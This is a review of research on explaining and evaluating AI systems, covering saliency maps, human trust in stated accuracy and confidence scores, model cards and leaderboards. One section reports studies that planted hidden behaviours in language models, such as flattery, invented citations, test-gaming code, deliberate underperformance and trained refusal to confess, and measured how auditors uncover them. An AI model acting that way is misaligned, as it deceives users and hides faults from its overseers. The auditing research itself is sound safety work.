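In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal particular faults. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier could sort empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned to use the background, and the maps correctly highlighted the background. The maps were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the maps for the mislabelled images looked much the same as maps from a model trained with the right labels.

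The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. Testers rejected the last model most firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most testers said that the map did not highlight what they expected. The researchers stress that some people still recommended that model, but its lower ratings with two of the three kinds of map suggest that the maps made many testers cautious.

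In a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't suspect the fault. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned a randomly chosen group that a model might rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a tag in the image. Participants saw either saliency maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much a model relies on a concept the user specified in advance. The table shows median ratings on the same scale.

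| What participants saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the flawed model. Among people without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral, and the researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective for this group. That conclusion seems slightly too harsh for saliency maps and concept scores, since a developer who moves from approval to doubt might investigate further. Influential training images, however, made people equally doubtful about the sound model.

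The researchers' tests on X-rays suggest why unsuspected faults are hard to find. They trained a model to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital's tag to the images of all the children who had not reached puberty. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but a developer who happened to inspect only images without the tag would miss this sign of the fault. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for a sound model that did not use it, which could lead developers to look for a fault that did not exist. When the irrelevant cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

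To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers did not use an explanation. They added the tag to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, and $j$ is the class whose training images carried the tag. The researchers called a model flawed if the score was above 0.85 and sound if the scores for all the cues were below 0.1. Any developer can run this test, but they must first think of the tag to check for.

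Explanations have exposed faults that nobody had pointed out beforehand, as LIME did with the snow behind the wolves and the message headers in the newsgroup posts. Both cues were easy to see and obviously irrelevant. Better methods may also expose less obvious cues. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compared two attribution methods and found that the one that did better on the paper's faithfulness tests also showed a planted cue more clearly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But even if an explanation contains a trace of the cue, a developer still has to notice it and realise what it means.

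### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers now run similar tests on language models by training a model to behave badly in a particular way and asking an auditor to identify the behaviour. In the largest comparison of tools, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stricter method for half.

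The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits per model with each tool.

| What the auditor had in addition to chat | Success rate |
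|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many responses with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools examined only what the model wrote. Each used a second AI to produce a wide range of prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

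Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either type improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

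Some individual behaviours were much easier to find with tools that examine a model's internal activity than with chat alone. In one set of audits, the auditor discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into features that researchers can label, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But the auditor also succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that only generated varied prompts.

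The auditor also failed to follow up good clues. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have. A more capable auditor might use the tools better.

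How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They trained the same quirk into models in different ways and matched how often the models showed it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the first group's outputs. Success averaged 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into a stage of a model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise. High success rates on planted faults may therefore overstate how well the tools find natural ones.

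The oracles had one advantage in that study. They worked from prompts unrelated to the quirk, whereas for most of the models, an AI that read only the responses to such prompts learned almost nothing about it. A few questions about military matters would probably have revealed the submarine quirk, but a developer would have to think to ask them. The tools generally did best when the researchers could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Developers often have earlier versions of their own models, but a fault already present in the earlier version would not stand out.

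Testing outputs alone can also fail. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could see only a model's responses could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In a contest that year, three of four human teams found a language model's hidden goal, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders.

### Explanations and well-chosen tests

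When developers already suspect a cause, testing it directly is usually cheap and more reliable than reading an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found that their internal tools did not help an AI predict the effects of changing a prompt. They also built an AI agent that makes the changes and measures the effects. The agent typically tries 5 to 15 changes per investigation and collects 10 or 30 responses to each, for a total of about one or two dollars. In one case, it traced a model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

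The difficulty is knowing what to test. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 came from such a person, 100 randomly chosen prompts would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. A developer who thought of varying the user's employer could find it with a few prompts. In the audits, none of the internal tools helped find this behaviour, but having the model write user messages did, because it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

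Explanations can supply such ideas. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that used internal tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with tests. But developers may not need the tools to get the idea. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least six times out of ten. One cause was a set of badly translated training examples that made a model answer English prompts in Russian. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new, but asking a language model for hypotheses takes almost no effort and is a sensible first step.

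For most faults, developers can expect more help from varied tests, followed by targeted changes to the input, than from explanations alone. Explanations are worth adding when tests find nothing or when the cause of a fault is unclear, as long as developers then test any suspected cause. Some questions have no clear-cut test, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being evaluated. Developers already use internal tools for such questions, but they cannot reliably tell when the tools are wrong.

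## Experiments that tell people how accurate or limited a system is

A developer who doubts a classifier can run more tests, but a loan officer using it usually gets only the results of someone else's tests, such as a note that the classifier is right 80% of the time. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) pointed out that there was not yet conclusive evidence on whether such information helps people use a model well, or which people it helps. Researchers can test this by giving people different information about the same system and comparing how they use or rate it.

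### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three such experiments with almost 3,800 online workers. Participants read details of 40 real speed dates, including how one person had rated the other, and predicted whether the person who gave the rating wanted to meet again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own.

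The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no accuracy figure for the model, and others saw a figure of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 other daters. All four models gave the same answers for the 40 dates in the experiment. Halfway through, participants learned how often they and the model had been right so far. The model's score was always 80%.

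Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, while a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made little difference compared with no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it accounted for only 1.4%, which was still significant. Paying people up to $4 extra for right answers, on top of a flat $1.50, had no detectable effect.

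Following a model more often is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a person is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the model is the one that is right is

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

When someone who is right 60% of the time disagrees with a model on a question with two possible answers, the model has a 61% chance of being right if it is 70% accurate and a 93% chance if it is 95% accurate, assuming their errors are independent. She should side with either model whenever they disagree, unless she has a specific reason to doubt an answer. The more accurate model should make her more confident about switching, but it shouldn't change the share of disagreements in which she switches.

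Only 3.4% of participants in the first experiment were at least as accurate as the model over the first 20 dates. A high stated accuracy therefore probably improved people's answers, because it led them to follow a model that was more accurate than they were. Yin and colleagues analysed how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it, but not whether their final answers improved. The same high figure would have made their answers worse if the model had been less accurate than they were.

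The second experiment tested 757 people with a model that was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. A stated accuracy of 90% still led to more switching than one of 60% among people who saw the perfect score, but the difference was not detectable among those who saw the poor score. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% and then an observed accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100%. On the next 20 dates, where everyone got the same advice, people followed the model more if they had seen it do well earlier. The stated accuracy still mattered, even after an observed accuracy of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

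People gave a lot of weight to a score based on only 20 dates. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or less on about one in eight sets of 20 cases. If the new cases resemble the test cases, it makes sense to pool the two results. A model that got 450 of 500 right in testing and 16 of 20 right in use has a combined score of 89.6%, so the feedback should hardly have weakened the effect of the stated figure. A stronger reaction makes sense only if the new cases might differ from the test cases, which users often have good reason to suspect.

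The feedback also told participants their own scores, and this may have affected them more than the model's score did. Even people who had read "90%" or "95%" and then saw the model score 80% agreed with it more often afterwards. Yin and colleagues suggest that people noticed that their own scores were lower than the model's. This analysis was exploratory, and everyone saw both scores on the same screen, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, people like the overconfident German estate agents could easily make some predictions by themselves before they use a model, to find out how good they are.

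When people have no performance figures, they seem to look for other signs of reliability. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance then depends on how often the model agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is risky because a model that shares a person's mistakes will look reliable to that person.

### Whether people misread the percentage

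Yin and colleagues' participants agreed with a model in only about 80% of their final answers when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, up from about 75% when no accuracy was stated. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) noticed this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, and wondered whether people didn't understand the percentage and whether a familiar comparison would help.

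In one study's main experiment, 281 people decided whether to approve each of ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, and a second also learned that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw the same figure with an analogy comparing the system to a five-day weather forecast, AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

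| What people saw with the advice | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Stated accuracy | 55% |
| Stated accuracy and an analogy | 48% |

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the advice, though a comparison of groups of about 90 to 100 people can easily miss a small effect. The group that saw analogies was significantly less accurate. In a second experiment, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn, and their reliance on the advice did not differ from one analogy to another.

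People who knew the subject of the analogy well rated their understanding of the system at about 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 among people who did not. He and colleagues didn't test what anyone actually understood. Some participants carried their opinion of the analogy's subject over to the system. One wrote, "I usually don't trust the weather forecast 7 days out", and distrusted the system too. Others said the percentage was already clear enough without the analogy.

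He and colleagues suspect that people relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own skill, but the study didn't measure how skilled people thought they were. The figures also suggest that people had trouble telling right advice from wrong. Their final decisions matched the AI's advice about 70% of the time, which is also how often the AI was right (seven of the ten applications). About half of their mistakes came from following wrong advice and half from rejecting right advice. These figures imply an agreement rate of about 66% and a recovery rate of about 20%. Participants were right 52% of the time, less than the 58% they would have achieved by accepting 70% of the advice at random.

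Their choices about which advice to reject were therefore worse than random. The researchers had deliberately included applications that mislead people, and participants in a pilot study without AI were right only 43% of the time. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 70%. Understanding "75% accurate" better could have led more people to accept all of it, but could not have helped them identify the three wrong recommendations.

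Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026), in *Human Misunderstanding of Stated AI Accuracy*, approach over- and underreliance through prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula in 1992 for the weight that people give to a probability $p$:

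$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

They estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61 from choices between gambles for money. If the same value applied to AI advice, people would treat a 95% accurate system as if it were 79% accurate, and a 75% accurate one as if it were 57% accurate. This distortion could help explain why people underuse very accurate systems, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the loan officer discounts her own chance of being right by the same formula, she will still rate the more accurate of the two higher. She would choose wrongly only if she distorted the system's accuracy more than her own, or had misjudged her own accuracy to begin with.

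### Disclosing limitations

A developer could show people where or how a system fails, instead of giving them a single figure. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 UK adults and an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. For each of 15 lesions, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. They did not have to diagnose anything or act on the advice, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

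Participants received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output even though the lesion was the same

People who saw the demonstration of limitations trusted the individual predictions more than people who saw no examples, at 73 compared with 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated the AI's accuracy to be about six points higher. Both differences shrank slightly but remained significant after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as people's general tendency to trust AI. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no such difference after the adjustment.

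The limitations themselves may not have caused the increase. People who saw one example of each kind got the same introduction without the demonstration, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the demonstration. A longer introduction alone may make a system seem more credible.

Whether the extra trust was better calibrated depends on the benchmark. Ventura and colleagues measured the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases each person saw. The group that saw the limitations differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. No other introduction differed reliably from having no examples. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent and count the results as partial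 support for their prediction that exposing limitations would calibrate trust best.

The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this small decline was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the introductions. The statistical models meant to track calibration over time didn't produce reliable estimates. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The result therefore provides little evidence about people who do find out when a system has been wrong.

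Ventura and colleagues claim that the cases people happened to see mattered far more than what they learned beforehand. They divided the cases into five sets of 15, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The set people saw accounted for 31% to 33% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case ratings were, and the introduction accounted for only about 3%.

Much of that gap probably comes from how they measured calibration. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70, whatever cases they see. People whose set had 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set had 50% would be 20 points off. The set would explain all the differences in calibration, even though it had no effect on anyone's rating. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and adding the introduction accounted for another 5.4%. These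 figures are better evidence, and they suggest that the set and the introduction had similarly small effects on trust.

Rieger and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. In two experiments, participants had to keep a changing process under control with an AI's help. Those who first learned about a specific weakness of the AI performed better than those who didn't, particularly when the AI made mistakes. After using the system, both groups trusted it about equally.

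The two studies told people about different kinds of limitation. Knowing that blurring can change a melanoma score doesn't help people decide which of 15 scores is wrong, because they can't tell from a single picture whether a slight change would have flipped the result. A warning about a particular situation tells people when to take over. Similarly, a note that the classifier wrongly rejects new franchise owners could help the loan officer know when to step in, whereas "results may vary with the quality of the data" would not help her with any file.

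### The same model with a different reputation

Most people first hear about a language model from a launch announcement, a ranking or a colleague. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these introductions affect people's opinions of a model after they have used it. The 162 participants each worked with one of six models, all now old. Three were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three were from Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.

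Participants first saw a page that named a model and gave scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they were about to use, for another third a stronger model from the same company, and for the rest a weaker one. Participants then worked with the model they were given to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms.

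| Rating before use | Model oversold | Described correctly | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

After about three tasks' worth of use, people with an oversold model lowered their ratings and people with an undersold one raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups' ratings narrowed but did not close. They don't report a separate test of the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain. Any remaining gap would be more impressive than it looks, because the group giving higher ratings would be the one using mostly weaker models. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the people with an oversold model were using the weakest one in its family, and two thirds of those with an undersold model were using the strongest.

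The finished work was better when the real model was stronger ($p$ = 0.0006), but the description made no significant difference ($p$ = 0.28). GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), though the human raters agreed with one another no better. A sample of this size could also miss a small effect of the description.

Morabito and colleagues explain that trust mattered less in the letter-writing task than in experiments with advice because a language model writes most of the letter whether or not the user trusts it. When a classifier gives advice, a person who distrusts it may reject a correct answer, which directly lowers her accuracy.

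In the acronym task, people whose model had been oversold sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and handed in work closer to the model's own wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to how the model was described, but the models themselves may account for some of it, since people with a weaker model have more reason to ask again.

Changes in people's ratings of the model had almost no relation to the quality of their work, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a model did good work. The changes were strongly related to whether people felt that the model had met their expectations. This second result matters less, because someone who says a model exceeded her expectations is in effect saying that she now thinks more of it than before.

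### Confidence in a single answer

A confidence score can, at least in principle, show people which of a system's answers are wrong, which even an accurate description of the whole system can't do. As Tejeda (2023) notes, people who solve problems together already use words and gestures to signal how sure they are. Friends playing a trivia game, for example, decide whose answer to give partly by how sure each person seems.

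A made-up example shows how much a score could help and how it could mislead. Suppose the classifier is right on 57 of 60 straightforward applications and 23 of 40 difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The officer is right on 70% of each kind. She follows the classifier when its displayed chance of being right is above 70% and otherwise uses her own judgment.

| Displayed chance that the label is right | Officer follows it on | Right decisions out of 100 |
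|---|---|---|
| 95% for straightforward cases, 58% for difficult ones | 60 applications | 85 |
| 80% for every case | all 100 | 80 |
| 95% for straightforward cases, 85% for difficult ones | all 100 | 80 |
| 65% for straightforward cases, 58% for difficult ones | none | 70 |

The scores in the top row are accurate and produce human–AI synergy. The uniform 80% is also accurate, since the classifier is right on 80 of the 100 applications, but it doesn't help the officer decide which cases to take over. Overconfident scores prevent this synergy because they hide the difficult cases. Underconfident scores do more harm in this example because they lead her to ignore a classifier that is more accurate than she is.

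Even accurate scores can mislead someone who misjudges her own ability. If the officer also finds the difficult applications hard and is right on only 55% of them, taking them over brings the total to 79, slightly lower than if she had accepted all of the system's answers. Bansal and colleagues may have seen something similar when their participants agreed less with low-confidence answers but did not become significantly more accurate.

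People can also mistake another number for the chance that an answer is right. Ventura and colleagues' interface displayed a melanoma score and a reliability score side by side. A melanoma score of 2 out of 100 means high confidence that the lesion is harmless, not low confidence in the answer. The reliability score measures how similar the picture is to the AI's training pictures, which is not the probability that the AI is right either. A lay user has no obvious way to combine the two scores. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 and the saliency map closely matched an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was 11.

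The evidence on whether people use confidence scores well is mixed. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high than when it was low or hidden, but in one by Green and colleagues, adding confidence scores did not make people more accurate (both are described by He and colleagues). Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave people confidence scores together with the model's stated and observed accuracy. Observed accuracy tended to affect people's trust, and whether they followed the model, more than confidence or stated accuracy did. This is unfortunate because, of the three, only confidence can differ from one answer to the next.

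Language models can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. The improvement seems to have come from people relying less on the AI when it was wrong, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that first-person wording works better, because two similar effects can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant one.

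Verbal doubt, like a numerical confidence score, helps only if the model expresses more of it when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues got their improvement by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. A model that opened every answer with "I'm not sure" would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, as cognitive forcing did in some experiments.

### Confidence compared with explanations

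Readers need less knowledge to use a confidence score than a feature attribution, which helps only someone who already knows the subject. A loan officer can use a score of 58% if she knows roughly how often she is right herself.

Experiments that tested both confidence scores and feature attributions mostly favour confidence scores. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, confidence scores improved reliance but charts of feature importance did not. Bansal and colleagues' participants achieved synergy on the beer reviews with confidence scores alone, and also highlighting words brought no further improvement. Green and colleagues' results slightly favour explanations, which helped with loan decisions but not with decisions about criminal defendants, while confidence scores did not raise accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant effect of either explanations or confidence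 scores across experiments.

Rationales may help more than probabilities when people can check them. Probabilities looked more promising than rationales on Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, but rationales did far better on the law questions, where ChatGPT often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. When readers see an argument for each option instead of only "97%" next to a wrong answer, they can at least look for the flaw.

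Developers can check a confidence score before release more easily than they can check an explanation. They can take past cases with known outcomes, group them by score and count how many answers were right in each group. The same count shows whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment with medical students, GPT-4o's confidence would have failed that check, because its most confident answers were hardly more often right than the rest. But the check has to use cases like the ones people will face. If the bank starts lending to a new kind of business, the screen may still show "95%" long after that figure has become inaccurate.

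## How model cards, system cards and leaderboards are written and used

In those experiments, researchers prepared the disclosures and showed them to every participant. In practice, developers decide what to disclose, and the people who choose or use a model may never look at it. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to list unsuitable uses and to break test results down by group. Several teams have since checked what developers actually write.

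### What developers put in model cards

Most of these audits cover Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, where the card is the main text on a model's page. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 42.8% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers often left the sections on evaluation and limitations empty or incomplete.

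Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). This is weak evidence that developers have become more diligent, because most popular models probably had cards in 2022 too.

About three quarters of the 500 models had safety-specific fields. Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words linked to particular risks and found terms about information security for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256, and about harmful bias for 183. These counts may overstate how much testing was done, since a developer can mention a risk without having tested for it. Many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and gave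 no test method or observed failures, so a company can't repeat any tests the developer ran. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs, so a company building on it can't tell whether it has inherited the other model's faults.

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) checked cards in more detail, but only for models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. For the 500 most-downloaded of these models, four people compared each card with the 39 entries in Hugging Face's template.

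| Entry | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Training data | 68% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |

For 23% of the models, users could not tell which output label meant "positive". These figures are worse than those for popular models in general, probably because most models in the sample had few users. The 100 most popular models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads of all the models of this kind that the researchers found.

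Even when developers supply information, readers may struggle to find it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation for five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. The leading developers also emphasised different topics. xAI wrote mostly about refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses of Grok 4.1, while Meta gave more attention to Llama 4's environmental footprint and how people could adapt the model, so a buyer could read both documents and still be unable to compare the models on the same risk.

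Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models. Three language models read what a search program had found online and judged whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%. Across the 50 models, the documentation lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200), hallucinations, meaning invented facts (124 of 200), and child safety (116 of 200).

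These scores measure whether information is available, not whether it is accurate or the tests were good. The sample also included vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense. A low score is still a reason for a buyer to ask the developer questions.

Language models could write the missing sections with little effort, but they may invent details to fill gaps. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write cards from research papers and found a trade-off between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the source. An audit that counts completed sections could therefore score a less accurate card higher. When the team built its reference cards, drafts by three different models agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little about them. A language model cannot recover test results from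 a developer's papers if the developer never ran the tests.

### Scores that outsiders can't reproduce

About 60% of the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues studied had no score in their cards. The team tested the others on tweets, product reviews and financial news, and about 88% did worse than their cards reported. The team concludes that 88% of developers overstated their models' performance.

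Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Almost none of the developers gave details of the data behind their scores, so the researchers substituted datasets from similar fields. A developer might truthfully report 90% on hotel reviews for a model that gets 70% on tweets. One of the paper's examples of a popular model that generalises poorly is german-sentiment-bert, a German-language model that was the 12th most downloaded but came 266th on a set of English tweets.

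The comparison shows that a reader can't assume a card's score applies to other data, and often can't find out what data the score came from. A developer could fix the second problem by adding one line that names the test set.

A thorough card is not a reliable sign of a good model either. The share of card entries that a developer had fully completed correlated weakly with the model's performance on the test sets (at most 0.23) but quite strongly with its download rank (0.62). *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link to popularity among 66,909 models of many kinds. The most popular tenth had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers and software.

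Both teams found associations, which can't show whether good cards attract users or developers take more trouble over cards for models that are already popular. Wu and colleagues counted features such as code blocks, tables and images, but didn't record whether a card described the model's limitations. Chae and colleagues counted words about safety and other governance topics and found almost no relation to downloads, although they compared only models that were already popular. These results would make sense if people read cards mainly to get a model running. Developers who wanted more downloads would then have good reason to add code examples but little reason to list failures.

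### How people choose models

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin's *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, five of them PhD students, about how they choose AI models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and five knew little or nothing about leaderboards. They trusted colleagues more than independent evaluators, and independent evaluators more than the companies selling the models. Many tried models on their own tasks, and some settled for one that was good enough. Published scores could be meaningless to participants who didn't work on language processing. One said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%", referring to a widely used test of general knowledge.

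Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them to narrow their options. The pattern seems weaker than that, because the researchers recorded this attitude in six participants and the use of leaderboards as a filter in only three. Any participant who had never checked a leaderboard could hardly have depended on one. All eight preferred leaderboards based on users' votes to those based on fixed tests, but the researchers had shown them examples of both, so some were probably giving a first impression.

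The interviews covered eight people recruited through one university and by referral, so they can't establish how common these practices are. Leaderboards may also influence choices more than the interviews suggest, because a colleague who recommends a model may have found it on one. Still, if computer scientists often choose models without consulting published results, people with less technical knowledge, such as a bank manager, probably do too.

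Staff at the City of Amsterdam had trouble using leaderboards. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people there, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, for *From Values to Benchmarks*. Interviewees widely considered raw scores impossible to interpret because they couldn't connect a number to what a model would do in their own project. Even technical staff did not know the common benchmarks. Interviewees also said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top scorer over a model that might work equally well in practice and better suit the city's other aims.

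The team therefore built a simpler overview of more than 30 models. It rates each from one to five on factuality and on honesty, meaning whether the model indicates when it lacks an answer. Icons show bias related to age, origin, disability and gender, and bars show cost and energy use. No model ranked first on every measure, so users have to decide which measures matter most.

A five-point scale keeps people from choosing a model because of a trivial difference, but it can hide a difference that matters for a particular job. The designers' choice of categories also affects which model people choose. Samson and colleagues drew mainly on an advisory board of nine city experts, who gave high priority to inclusion and sustainability. The 429 users of the city's chatbot who answered a survey cared much more about quality and factual accuracy. The experts reviewed the overview before publication,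 but their approval doesn't show that staff choose better models with it.

Another approach is to let users decide what the ranking measures. LMArena, recently renamed Arena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI. The overall ranking therefore gives a lot of weight to what software developers ask for. The ranking for data processing and analysis was quite different (its correlation with the overall ranking was 0.60). No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for this topic.

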